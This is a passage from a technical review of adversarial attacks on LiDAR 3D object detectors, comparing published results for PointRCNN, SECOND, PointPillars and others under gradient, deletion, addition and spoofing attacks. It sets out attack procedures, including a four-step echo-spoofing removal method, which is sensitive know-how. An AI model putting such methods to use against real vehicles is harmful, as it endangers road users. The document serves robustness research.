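The published formula for the second step divides by the norm of the gradient for the whole scan. Taken literally, this would spread one step across all the points, so with a step of 3.3 mm and 20,000 points, the typical point would move about 0.02 mm. Dividing each point's gradient by its own length, as above, is the more plausible reading. To first order, it is also the best use of a per-point budget.

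The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single gradient step, while its iterative version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. MI-FGM adds momentum, a running combination of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient does not misdirect the search. PGD starts from random displacements within the budget and then iterates, which reduces the risk of getting stuck near the clean scan. Zhang and colleagues tested FGM, MI-FGM and PGD.

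### One update on one point

With a budget of $\epsilon = 10$ cm, a step of $\epsilon/30$ is 3.33 mm. In an invented example, a point on a car has a detection-loss gradient of $(2, -1, 2)$ per metre along the forward, left and upward axes. The gradient has length 3, so the unit direction is $(0.67, -0.33, 0.67)$. Ignoring the distance penalty, one step moves the point 2.2 mm forwards, 1.1 mm to the right and 2.2 mm up, and raises the loss by about $3 \times 0.00333 = 0.01$.

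That is a small gain for one point, but 1,000 points with gradients of this length have a combined effect of about 10. A point with a gradient a hundred times smaller also moves 3.33 mm, because the normalisation keeps only the gradient's direction.

After 30 steps in the same direction, the point has used its whole 10 cm budget. Suppose it is now 6 cm ahead of its original position and 8 cm above it, and the new gradient points straight ahead. The next step takes it to 6.33 cm ahead and 8 cm above, a distance of 10.20 cm. Clipping scales both coordinates by 10/10.20, which gives 6.21 cm and 7.84 cm. The point has moved along the surface of its sphere of allowed positions and is now farther forward and slightly lower. A run of 40 steps allows about ten such corrections.

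A point that is not critical in any channel may have a gradient of zero, which gives this procedure no direction to move it. FGM leaves such a point in place, while PGD leaves it at its random starting displacement. PGD therefore moves nearly every point in the scan, even if only a minority of the movements harm detection.

### Results on eight detectors

Zhang and colleagues attacked eight detectors on the validation scans of KITTI and Waymo, using public pre-trained weights where they could. PointRCNN and 3DSSD are point-based, PV-RCNN combines point and voxel features, and the other five use voxels or pillars. None of the eight is graph-based. The perturbation budgets $\epsilon$ were 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 cm, and the iterative attacks took 40 steps of $\epsilon/30$. The ordinary attack hardly worked on the voxel-based detectors, so for these the researchers re-voxelized the moved points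 and reversed the direction of the steps.

The table gives mAP on KITTI under PGD, with the mAP ratio for the largest budget in the last column.

| Detector | Clean | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | Ratio at 10 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 65.46 | 39.88 | 10.49 | 14.44 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 63.47 | 40.56 | 13.63 | 19.07 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 54.78 | 22.09 | 4.90 | 7.28 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 68.36 | 63.04 | 35.37 | 49.80 |
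| PDV | 75.91 | 74.13 | 67.10 | 46.77 | 61.61 |
| SECOND | 69.64 | 68.01 | 64.03 | 49.30 | 70.80 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 73.29 | 71.80 | 56.22 | 75.11 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 74.01 | 70.81 | 59.67 | 80.24 |

The study's body text gives PointPillars' ratio as 72.82%, a misprint for 7.28%. The wrong figure would make the most vulnerable of the eight detectors look like one of the more robust ones.

The results at 5 cm are good evidence that the point-based networks amplify small movements. If a detector drew perfect boxes and the attack pulled all six faces inwards by 5 cm, the IoU would still be 0.85 for the median KITTI car and 0.71 for the median pedestrian, high enough for both boxes to count as correct. Yet PointRCNN lost 45% of its mAP at this budget and 3DSSD lost 43%. Real boxes have some error before the attack, which accounts for part of the loss, but probably not all of it.

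Attacks that recomputed the gradient at each step were much stronger. At 10 cm, PointRCNN kept 45.40% of its mAP under single-step FGM, 17.76% under MI-FGM and 14.44% under PGD. The ratios for 3DSSD were 59.05%, 22.27% and 19.07%. The gradient at the clean scan is evidently a poor predictor of how the detectors behave 10 cm away, so a linear analysis of these networks holds only over shorter distances.

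The order was similar on Waymo. Zhang and colleagues concluded that detectors are more robust there and credited the denser scans. Their figures support this for some detectors. At 10 cm, PDV kept 61.61% of its mAP on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo, while PV-RCNN kept 49.80% and 72.4%. But PointRCNN and 3DSSD, the two detectors that read points directly, kept only 12.1% and 16.3% on Waymo, slightly less than on KITTI.

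### Deleting and adding points

The same gradients can guide an attack that moves nothing. To delete points, Zhang and colleagues give each one a saliency score

$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial p_i} \right\|_2$$

and remove those with the highest scores. They spread the deletions over ten rounds and recompute the scores after each, since removing one critical point can make another critical. In a scan of 20,000 points, the largest setting of 2% removes 400.

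The score only roughly predicts the effect of deleting a point. It measures the effect of moving a point slightly, while the effect of deleting a critical point depends on how far its value exceeds the next largest. Deleting a point with a steep gradient could therefore change very little if another point's value is nearly as large.

To add points, Zhang and colleagues copy the most salient points and shift the copies with the same kind of gradient update, leaving the originals in place. They added 164 points per scan on KITTI and 500 on Waymo. Xiang and colleagues had introduced this approach for PointNet, starting from critical points. That starting position suits a max-pooling network because a copy of a critical point exactly equals the current maximum in some channel. The copy has no effect at first, but even a slight move in the right direction raises the maximum. *Integrated Simulation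 Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adopts the same three attacks.

To measure how visible the changes are, Zhang and colleagues use the Chamfer distance. It takes each original point's distance to the nearest point in the attacked scan, and each attacked point's distance to the nearest original point, and adds the two averages:

$$D_C(X, X_a) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{p \in X} \min_{p' \in X_a} \|p - p'\| + \frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{p' \in X_a} \min_{p \in X} \|p - p'\|$$

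The next table compares the attacks on KITTI, with a budget of 10 cm for moved points and 30 cm for added ones. Each cell gives the mAP ratio in per cent, followed by the Chamfer distance.

| Detector | Move points | Delete 2% | Add 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 14.44 / 0.0142 | 68.49 / 0.0100 | 72.86 / 0.0005 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 / 0.0129 | 57.75 / 0.0222 | 68.27 / 0.0005 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 / 0.0125 | 63.21 / 0.0183 | 90.56 / 0.0004 |
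| SECOND | 70.80 / 0.0125 | 67.92 / 0.0260 | 85.50 / 0.0004 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 / 0.0125 | 65.14 / 0.1116 | 89.80 / 0.0001 |
| Mean of all eight | 47.29 / 0.0127 | 62.50 / 0.0291 | 81.89 / 0.0004 |

Of the eight detectors, PointRCNN is among the least robust to moving points but the most robust to deleting them, so its weakness is specific to coordinates, at least under these attacks. Deleting 2% of the points reduced SECOND's mAP slightly more than moving all of them. 3DSSD did badly under every attack. Its sampling keeps few points per object, which might explain its sensitivity to deletion, though the study did not test this.

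The printed formula for the Chamfer distance uses plain distances, but the reported values fit squared distances better. If every point moves 10 cm, the Chamfer distance could be as high as 0.2 with plain distances but at most 0.02 with squared ones, and the reported average is 0.0127. If the distances are squared, the root-mean-square displacement was at least 8 cm. Much of this movement may be harmless, because a random start spread evenly through a 10 cm sphere already produces a root-mean-square displacement of 7.7 cm.

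When points are deleted, only the removed points contribute to the distance, because every remaining point coincides with an original. Dividing SECOND's distance of 0.0260 by the 2% of points removed gives 1.3, so the typical removed point was more than a metre from its nearest surviving neighbour, whether or not the distances are squared. The attack probably emptied patches of the scan instead of thinning it evenly, although a few isolated points far from the sensor could also dominate the average.

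The Chamfer distance averages over the entire scan, so it is also a weak test of whether anyone would notice an attack. It would stay small even if all 164 added points sat on two cars.

### The choice of loss

The attack of Zhang and colleagues maximises the detector's own training loss, which sums classification and box errors over many predictions. This loss is convenient to use, but maximising it is not quite the same as lowering mAP, which is the attacker's goal. For example, pushing a box from 1 m off target to 2 m off raises the box error, even though the box already counted as wrong when computing AP. The attack can therefore use some of its perturbation budget on changes that do not lower mAP any further.

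IoU-S, an attack that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims at the confidence of each detection instead. Chandorkar and colleagues, who tested it, give the formula

$$c = \sqrt{P \cdot I}$$

where $P$ is the predicted class probability and $I$ is a score for the overlap of the box. The attack searches for the altered scan that makes $c$ as small as possible. It comes in three versions, which move, delete or add points.

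The derivatives explain how this loss directs the search:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{I}{P}}, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial I} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{P}{I}}$$

A detection with class probability $P = 0.9$ and overlap score $I = 0.8$ has a confidence of 0.85. If the attack lowers the overlap score to 0.4, the confidence falls to 0.60, and its derivatives become 0.33 with respect to class probability and 0.75 with respect to overlap. A small reduction in overlap then lowers the confidence more than twice as much as an equal reduction in class probability. The attack therefore tends to concentrate on whichever factor is already lower, and driving either one to zero is enough to remove the detection.

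An attack can lower a detector's confidence without lowering its AP, because AP depends only on the order of the detections. Halving every confidence would leave AP unchanged, even though downstream software might then discard all the boxes. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, moving points with IoU-S lowered FocalFormer3D's average confidence for cars on nuScenes by 59.2% but its AP by only 38.9%. For CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector that locates objects by their centres, confidence fell by 41.8% and AP by 65.5%.

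The ranking of detectors also changed between the two studies. Under PGD on Waymo, PointPillars kept about 5% of its mAP in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Under IoU-S on the same dataset, it lost only 9.4% of its AP on cars, while CenterPoint lost 91.0% and FocalFormer3D 88.5%. The attack's loss function may not be the only reason, because the studies differ in training and attack settings, and the mAP figure averages several classes while the AP figures cover only cars. Chandorkar and colleagues note that attacks are biased against particular designs. A ranking of detectors under one attack may therefore not hold under another.

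Chandorkar and colleagues also looked at measures other than AP. Across their attacks, the number of missed objects generally rose more than the number of false detections. Among boxes that still counted as correct on nuScenes, heading accuracy fell the most. When the attack moved points, nearby objects were about as easy to attack as distant ones, even though the nearby ones have many more points. An attacker who can move every point gets more gradients to exploit when there are more points, which may cancel any benefit from redundancy. It remains unknown how PointRCNN or 3DSSD would fare under IoU-S.

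### A replication on two detectors

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework for such tests. The target detector runs as a separate service and returns predictions or gradients on request, so testers can attack it without merging its code with theirs. The paper's detection experiments cover only SECOND and PointPillars.

Their white-box attack uses the settings of Zhang and colleagues: PGD with a random start, 40 steps and a step size of $\epsilon/30$. On KITTI objects of moderate difficulty, SECOND kept 90.91% of its mAP at 5 cm and 65.48% at 10 cm, while PointPillars kept 33.02% and 10.59%. Zhang and colleagues reported similar ratios, particularly at 5 cm: 91.9% and 70.80% for SECOND, and 32.86% and 7.28% for PointPillars. When the budget doubled, the Chamfer distance for SECOND tripled from 0.00403 to 0.01247, which again fits a formula that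 uses squared distances better than one that uses plain distances.

Gkillas and colleagues also attacked the two detectors on 3,000 frames from the driving simulator CARLA. At 10 cm, SECOND kept 73.21% of its mAP and PointPillars 3.46%. Deleting points did much less damage on CARLA than on the real scans in KITTI. With 1.5% of the points removed, SECOND kept 85.32% of its mAP on CARLA and 67.98% on KITTI. Tests on simulated scans may therefore underestimate how much a detector depends on a few informative points, although differences between the scenes could also explain the gap.

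The replication is further evidence that PointPillars is fragile under this attack and that SECOND is less so. It provides no new evidence on point-based detectors, and the precise ratios for PointRCNN and 3DSSD still come from Zhang and colleagues.

### How bad the worst case is

A gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the damage possible within the perturbation budget, and there is direct evidence that these attacks did not reach the worst case.

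On KITTI at 10 cm, PDV's mAP was 46.77 under PGD, 45.05 under single-step FGM, and 37.14 under MI-FGM. FGM's perturbation was within PGD's budget, yet PGD's forty steps found a weaker one. MI-FGM also lowered PointRCNN's mAP more than PGD did at 5 cm, to 34.14 compared with 39.88. A careful evaluation would run several attacks on each scan and keep the worst result.

The addition attack has a similar problem. 3DSSD's mAP fell to 45.29 when added points could shift by up to 10 cm, but only to 59.23 when they could shift by up to 1 m. The larger budget allows every position that the smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack under it must lower mAP at least as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets the added points drift away from the places where they do the most harm. Gkillas and colleagues found the same pattern with SECOND, which kept 65.28% of its mAP at 0.5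 m and 71.12% at 0.7 m.

These failures cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A better search could only lower PointRCNN's ratio of 14.44%, so we can still conclude that PointRCNN is fragile. SECOND's 70.80% is much less certain, especially because perturbations computed on some other detectors damaged it more than those computed from its own gradients. The white-box results therefore show that point-based detectors can fail badly, but not how much of the gap between them and voxel-based detectors is real.

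The attack is also slow, because the attacker must compute a new perturbation for each scan. Yang and colleagues measured 100 ms per scan for PointRCNN, so forty passes would take at least 4 seconds, even without backpropagation. Waymo's cars record about ten scans per second. Faster hardware reduces the delay, but the standard attack is better suited to recorded data than to a moving car.

The largest budget is also generous compared with ordinary sensor error. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues simulate range error and vibration with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 6 cm along each axis. The root-mean-square displacement is about 10 cm, the same as their largest budget. This much noise is pessimistic for a scanner in good condition, since the one used for KITTI has a nominal distance accuracy of about 2 cm.

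At budgets close to that figure, the detectors lose some accuracy but keep most of it. Under PGD with a 1 cm budget, PointRCNN kept 90% of its mAP and 3DSSD kept 89%. With 3 cm, PointRCNN kept 72% and 3DSSD kept 77%, compared with 95% for SECOND. Random sensor errors of the same size should do much less harm.

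## Comparisons that test whether reading raw points is the cause

With PGD and a 10 cm budget, PointRCNN kept 14% of its mAP on KITTI and SECOND kept 71%. PointRCNN may be more fragile because it reads exact coordinates, or PGD may work better on networks that read raw points than on networks that sort them into voxels first. The two detectors differ in many other ways, so their scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues ran several experiments that provide better evidence by changing one component at a time.

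### An attack that improved its target

SECOND gets position from each occupied voxel's place on the grid as well as from the average coordinates of its points, but the gradient covers only the averages. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on SECOND:

1. They changed the averages but left every voxel in its place.
2. They moved the points and re-voxelized them, as the detector would if it received an altered scan.
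3. They re-voxelized the points and also reversed every step, so that the points moved in the direction that should have lowered the loss.

The table gives SECOND's mAP ratio in per cent under PGD.

| Version of the attack | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-voxelization | 99.60 | 99.47 | 99.35 | 99.20 | 98.63 |
| Re-voxelization | 101.26 | 99.71 | 101.78 | 103.19 | 93.77 |
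| Re-voxelization, reversed steps | 97.67 | 95.12 | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 |

A ratio above 100% means that SECOND did better on the attacked scans than on the clean ones. The attacks failed in these cases, so we can learn very little from these ratios about how SECOND would perform under an effective attack.

The reversed steps are even stronger evidence that the attack was at fault. To first order, if a set of displacements raises the loss, the opposite set lowers it by the same amount. Reversing the steps should therefore have helped SECOND, yet it removed 29% of the mAP. The gradient evidently did not predict well what would happen after re-voxelization. Zhang and colleagues found the reversal by trial and error, and there is no reason to expect the exact opposite of a misleading gradient to be the most harmful direction. The ratio of 70.80% is therefore only an upper bound, possibly a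 loose one, on SECOND's robustness.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that re-voxelization breaks up the attack's computed pattern. This explains why the ordinary attack does little, but not why the opposite one does so much more, since a scrambled pattern should be about equally harmless in both directions. Perhaps the averages and the grid positions have opposite effects on the loss. As an invented example, suppose that moving a car's points in the gradient's direction raises the loss by 1 per metre through the averages but lowers it by 3 per metre through the grid positions. A single point either stays in its voxel or jumps to another, but over many points the grid positions shift on average by as much as the points do. A 10 cm movement then changes the loss by $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, which helps the detector, and the opposite movement raises the loss by 0.2.

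The result without re-voxelization is consistent with this explanation. The gradient was valid in that test because only the voxel averages changed, but PGD removed only 1.4% of the mAP at 10 cm. SECOND apparently gets most of its geometry from which voxels are occupied, and the gradient contains no information about occupancy.

The perturbation direction that lowers mAP also depends on voxel size. The next table gives SECOND's mAP ratio under 10 cm perturbations, with re-voxelization, for four voxel sizes.

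| Voxel size (m) | Ordinary steps | Reversed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 93.77 | 70.80 |
| 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.2 | 101.10 | 74.23 |
| 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.4 | 93.61 | 97.37 |
| 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.4 | 89.55 | 101.78 |

With the largest voxels, the ordinary gradient harms the detector and the reversed one helps it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fewer points leaving their voxels. Larger voxels also describe position more coarsely, so the network probably relies more on the averages, which the gradient does cover. The table does not show that SECOND is most robust with large voxels, because even the better of the two directions may suit some voxel sizes much less well than others.

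### A learned attack on voxel features

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of re-voxelization by attacking the voxel features directly. They train a small convolutional network, with about 48,000 parameters, to change each voxel's feature vector while the detector's weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards a high detection loss and penalises large changes, changes that push all voxels the same way, and changes concentrated in one coordinate. After training, the attack takes one pass through the small network (1.2 to 2.0 ms per scan) instead of forty gradient steps.

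The voxels stay in place on the grid, so this attack resembles the version of PGD without re-voxelization, although it also changes the intensity values. On KITTI, it lowered SECOND's AP by 8.28% on average, with drops of 13.9% for cyclists, 13.2% for pedestrians and only 0.16% for cars. For objects 10 to 30 m away, the mean change corresponds to 0.9 to 2.6 cm and the largest to 6 to 18 cm.

The negligible loss on cars is further evidence that SECOND hardly uses the averages to detect them. The averages seem to matter more for small objects. PGD removed only 1.4% of SECOND's mAP in this way, even with a 10 cm budget, so more damage was probably possible here too. The change in intensity could account for part of the difference.

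CenterPoint did worse on nuScenes, where its mAP fell from 55.4 to 42.2, a loss of 23.9%. Barriers lost 68% of their AP and buses lost 5%. (Abraha and colleagues call the mAP a weighted average, but it matches the plain mean of their ten class scores.) So a voxel-based detector can lose a lot of accuracy even when all its voxels stay in place. We can't tell why CenterPoint lost more than SECOND, because the dataset, the detector and the attack's training settings all differed. The attack also requires access to the detector's internals, because moving the actual points would change the voxels too. Abraha and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to PointRCNN or to graph networks, which have no voxel features to alter.

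### PointPillars without local offsets

PointPillars reads a grid, yet it kept only 7.28% of its mAP under 10 cm perturbations, a smaller share than either point-based detector kept. Zhang and colleagues considered three possible reasons: its large cells, its lack of 3D convolutions and the way it encodes points.

Varying the pillar width between 8 and 20 cm made little difference. The ratio at 10 cm stayed between 1.76% and 7.53%, with no clear trend.

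The encoding made a large difference. PointPillars normally describes each point by its absolute coordinates, its intensity, and its offsets from the average of the points in its pillar and from the pillar's centre. Zhang and colleagues removed the offsets separately and together, which changed the mAP ratio under PGD as follows.

| Encoding | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and intensity only | 83.77 | 64.25 |
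| With offset from the average | 49.65 | 25.24 |
| With offset from the pillar's centre | 36.50 | 11.59 |
| With both offsets | 32.86 | 7.28 |

All four versions contain the small max-pooling PointNet, but the version without offsets, at 64.25%, is close to the voxel-based PDV (61.61%) and SECOND. This suggests that the PointNet alone is not enough to make a detector fragile. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PointPillars is vulnerable because of its encoding, not because of the size of its pillars or the lack of 3D convolutions.

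The offsets probably matter because of the scale of the inputs. In a standard pillar, which is 16 cm wide, a point lies at most 8 cm from the centre along either ground axis, so a 5 cm movement is more than half that distance. The effect of the offsets is the best experimental support for the idea that local coordinates amplify small movements.

PointRCNN and 3DSSD also use local coordinates in every set abstraction layer, so they may be fragile for the same reason. But their neighbourhoods are mostly wider than a pillar, and Zhang and colleagues did not test either detector without relative coordinates. Removing these coordinates could substantially reduce accuracy on clean scans. PointRCNN lost most of its car AP on clean scans when Shi and colleagues did not convert points to the proposal's coordinate frame.

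Removing the offsets may also have weakened the attack. Without them, the gradient covers only absolute coordinates, while the detector still has each pillar's position on the ground plan. PGD failed on SECOND in a similar situation. Zhang and colleagues report one ratio for each encoding and do not compare ordinary and reversed steps, so some of the rise from 7.28% to 64.25% could come from a worse attack rather than a better detector. The ratios also don't show how much the offsets contribute to clean accuracy.

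### Model size, stages and mixed designs

Neither a detector's size nor its number of stages explains the gap. PointRCNN and SECOND have similar parameter counts (4.04 million and 5.33 million) but very different ratios. Part-A² has 63.81 million parameters, about twelve times as many as SECOND, but its ratio is only slightly higher than SECOND's.

Among the voxel-based detectors, the two-stage Voxel-RCNN had a ratio about 9 percentage points higher than the one-stage SECOND. Among the point-based detectors, the two-stage PointRCNN had a ratio about 5 percentage points lower than the one-stage 3DSSD. These differences go in opposite directions and are small compared with the gap between the voxel-based and point-based groups. PDV was the most accurate of the eight detectors on clean scans but had a lower ratio than SECOND, so high accuracy didn't guarantee robustness. Eight detectors are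 enough to rule out a dominant effect of size or number of stages, but not a weak one.

PV-RCNN adds features from raw points to a voxel-based network. It kept 49.80% of its mAP under PGD and 46.02% under MI-FGM, the variant with momentum, while Voxel-RCNN kept 80.24% and 92.20%. Zhang and colleagues think the point features are the likely cause. These features could make PV-RCNN more sensitive to coordinates, but they also provide a gradient that remains valid when points change voxels. Like the experiment with PointPillars' encoding, the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

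### Four grid-based detectors under other attacks

Chandorkar and colleagues didn't attack any point-based detectors, but their results show whether a grid protects a detector from attacks that don't rely on plain PGD. They argue that classical attacks like PGD often produce noise that a grid-based encoder filters out, so they chose attacks designed for LiDAR detectors.

CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels, while PointPillars and PillarNeSt use pillars. All four were tested against the three versions of IoU-S, which attack detection confidence by moving, adding or deleting points. They were also tested against an attack that suppresses the internal features contributing most to detection and amplifies those contributing least. The table gives the relative loss of AP for cars on nuScenes, in per cent.

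| Detector | Move points | Add points | Delete points | Attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 8.6 |

When points were moved, CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its AP for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined, and FocalFormer3D lost 81.5%, compared with 38.9% for PillarNeSt and 23.9% for PointPillars. Sorting points into voxels did not protect CenterPoint or FocalFormer3D from changes in coordinates.

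Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillars are more robust than voxels, and suggest that combining points vertically makes a detector less sensitive to small movements. However, Zhang and colleagues found PointPillars to be the least robust of the eight detectors they tested. In their tests, PointPillars kept most of its mAP when the attacker added points but almost none when the attacker moved them, whereas Chandorkar and colleagues found that adding points did the most damage and moving them did little.

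The two studies differ in several ways that could produce this reversal:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chandorkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Two point-based, one mixed, five grid-based | Four grid-based |
| Attack that moves points | PGD on the training loss | IoU-S on the confidence |
| Strength | Six budgets, 0.5 to 10 cm | One result per attack |
| Data | KITTI and Waymo | nuScenes and Waymo |
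| Main measure | mAP over three classes | AP by class group, and confidence |

PointPillars' results also differ greatly between the two studies on Waymo, which both used, so the choice of dataset cannot be the whole explanation. Training may contribute, because Chandorkar and colleagues trained PointPillars themselves on both datasets and acknowledge that their settings may not have been optimal.

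The perturbation budget could explain more, but whether IoU-S moved points slightly or far, the results don't support the idea that a grid makes a detector robust. Under PGD with a budget of only 1 cm, PointPillars lost 18.5% of its mAP on KITTI, not far from the 10.0% of car AP it lost under IoU-S. If IoU-S moved points only slightly, the two PointPillars results would be roughly compatible, but CenterPoint would have lost 65.5% of its car AP to very small movements, and voxels would look far more fragile than they do under PGD. If IoU-S moved points as far as PGD's larger budgets allow, it was a poor attack on PointPillars.

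The high losses from both studies show that PointPillars is vulnerable to well-chosen point movements and additions. The small loss of 10.0% is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack may only have been badly matched to its target.

The choice of attacks also limits the comparison between pillars and voxels. Chandorkar and colleagues deliberately included at least one attack biased against each design. They expected moving points to be effective against voxels and adding points to be effective against pillars, and the results matched. Ranking the detectors by their worst result for cars in the table doesn't separate pillars from voxels: PointPillars lost 85.4%, CenterPoint 65.5%, FocalFormer3D 38.9% and PillarNeSt 32.2%.

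CenterPoint and PillarNeSt are a closer match because both use the same kind of detection head. Moving the points lowered CenterPoint's car AP about three times as much as PillarNeSt's, so the head alone can't explain CenterPoint's weakness. The difference could come from the pillars, from PillarNeSt's combination of maximum and average pooling, or from its backbone, which its designers pre-trained on images.

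Chandorkar and colleagues suspect that the larger voxel-based detectors memorise typical shapes and point densities. To test this, they would need versions of one detector that differ only in capacity. Zhang and colleagues' results on model size do not support the idea, though none of their detectors is as recent as FocalFormer3D.

### Whether denser scans help

Zhang and colleagues found that most of their detectors were more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, and they attribute this to Waymo's denser scans, which combine five LiDARs and record the first two echoes of each pulse. But Waymo also has more varied scenes and 158,361 training frames, compared with 3,712 in the usual KITTI split. A larger training set could make a detector more robust even without denser scans. Thinning the Waymo scans and retraining the same detectors would separate the two effects.

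Chandorkar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by comparing nuScenes with the denser Waymo dataset. Under the attack that moves points, CenterPoint's loss of car AP rose from 65.5% on nuScenes to 91.0% on Waymo, and FocalFormer3D's rose from 38.9% to 88.5%. The losses for the two pillar-based detectors barely changed. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that a dense scan gives the attacker more detail to manipulate.

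Much of this difference could come from how each dataset scores boxes. nuScenes matches boxes by centre distance alone, while Waymo's standard metric uses IoU, which also penalises errors in size and heading. CenterPoint's average confidence for cars fell by 41.8% on nuScenes but only 25.6% on Waymo, and FocalFormer3D's fell by 59.2% on nuScenes but only 11.5% on Waymo. On Waymo, AP collapsed while confidence fell only moderately, which is what we would expect if the detectors still found the cars but drew inaccurate boxes.

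Comparing objects within one dataset avoids the change of metric. Chandorkar and colleagues grouped objects by point count and found that, for most combinations of detector and attack, objects with more points were harder to attack. But when the attack moved points, its success against CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D hardly depended on point count. PointRCNN and 3DSSD were also no more robust on Waymo than on KITTI. Extra points therefore seem to help only some detectors when the attacker can move every point.

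### Displacements chosen without gradients

One way to remove the attack's bias is to choose the displacements without consulting any detector's gradient. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, did this with six detectors on KITTI: PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, PointPillars, SECOND, Part-A² and the grid-based VoxSeT. They altered only the points inside the boxes that each detector had predicted on the clean scan, changing either a quarter or half of them. The tests form five levels:

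- Level 1 shifts randomly chosen points in random directions.
- Level 2 shifts randomly chosen points towards the centre of the box.
- Level 3 shifts the outermost points towards the centre.
- Level 4 adds or deletes points at random.
- Level 5 adds or deletes points in the outer part of the object.

At level 1, a point may move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.5 cm for the median KITTI car. None of the six detectors lost much accuracy, which fits the earlier argument that random movements are inefficient attacks. At level 2, with half the points shifted, all six fell to around 75% of their clean mAP. At levels 2 and 3, only the centre of the box limits the shifts, so a point at the front of a car could move well over a metre.

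PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the highest share of their mAP at level 2 and above. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear relation between a detector's type and its robustness. PointRCNN's objects were among the most altered according to the distance measures, so its test was not easier. However, it missed relatively many pedestrians.

PointRCNN did not rank near the bottom, as would be expected if reading raw points made a detector fragile to displaced points in general. These results suggest that its weakness is specific to displacements that an attacker has optimised against a network. They are limited evidence about the worst case, because a simple rule such as "move towards the centre" covers very few of the possible displacements. The study also includes only one purely point-based detector.

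The restriction to points inside the boxes may also matter. When Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari enlarged the boxes to include some of the surroundings and repeated level 3, the mAP ratio fell for all six detectors. PGD moves points throughout the scene, so it can exploit the surroundings much more fully.

### Explanations that remain

A detector can be fragile without reading raw points, since CenterPoint starts from voxels and still lost most of its car AP. Reading raw points is probably not enough to make a detector fragile either. PointPillars without offsets applies a PointNet to raw points and kept most of its mAP, though this result is less certain because of the doubts about the attack.

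A more specific explanation is that point-based detectors describe points by local offsets and learn features that change steeply over a few centimetres. Another is that PGD gets a reliable gradient from these detectors but a misleading one from SECOND. Both are probably partly true, and they are hard to separate because a steep response to coordinates makes a network sensitive to perturbations and also gives gradient attacks a stronger signal.

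Two experiments would help measure how much of the gap between SECOND and PointRCNN comes from the attack and how much from PointRCNN's use of relative coordinates. In the first, an attacker could test each proposed step on SECOND after re-voxelization and keep only the steps that raise the loss, within the same 10 cm budget. If SECOND's ratio fell close to PointRCNN's, most of the gap would be due to the attack. In the other, retraining PointRCNN to rely less on relative coordinates would show how much of its weakness comes from them, if it could still detect objects. Perturbations transferred from other models already push SECOND below 70.80%, so Zhang and colleagues decline to conclude from the white-box results that voxel-based detectors are more robust.

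## Evidence on graph neural networks

Zhang and colleagues did not test any graph-based detectors. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) provides the main direct evidence, from tests of Point-GNN and PointRCNN on KITTI. However, its attack uses no gradients and moves points outside an object's box. The results therefore show how well the detectors work when points are missing or misplaced, not when points are shifted by small, optimised amounts.

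### The removal attack

The attack imitates a device that sends false echoes to the LiDAR. If the LiDAR records only the strongest echo along each ray, a false echo that appears to come from behind a car replaces the real point on the car. Hau and colleagues simulated this by editing recorded scans and left trials with a real laser to later work. For each target object, the attack has four steps:

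1. Collect the points inside the object's box.
2. Keep those within a horizontal angle of 10°, measured from the left edge of the box.
3. Pick some of these at random, up to a budget of between 10 and 200 points.
4. Push each picked point back along its ray by a random distance.

The limits of 10° and 200 points come from earlier spoofing experiments. A car seen side-on spans more than 10° when it is closer than about 22 m, so the attack cannot reach some of its points.

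The attack uses no information from the detector, so it avoids the main doubt about the comparison of PointRCNN with SECOND, which is that PGD may have had better gradients for PointRCNN. But a random choice of points is far from the worst case, and the budget is a number of points rather than a distance. For the target object, the effect is closer to removing points than to perturbing them, except that the missing points reappear behind the object.

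The table gives AP at moderate difficulty on the 3,769 KITTI validation scans. The figures in brackets are the percentages of clean AP that each detector kept.

| Points moved | Car, PointRCNN | Car, Point-GNN | Pedestrian, PointRCNN | Pedestrian, Point-GNN | Cyclist, PointRCNN | Cyclist, Point-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.61 | 88.82 | 54.88 | 70.34 | 56.33 | 64.44 |
| 10 | 65.09 (83) | 78.33 (88) | 42.96 (78) | 70.25 (100) | 39.04 (69) | 64.17 (100) |
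| 20 | 59.57 (76) | 71.38 (80) | 40.38 (74) | 64.01 (91) | 31.67 (56) | 52.78 (82) |
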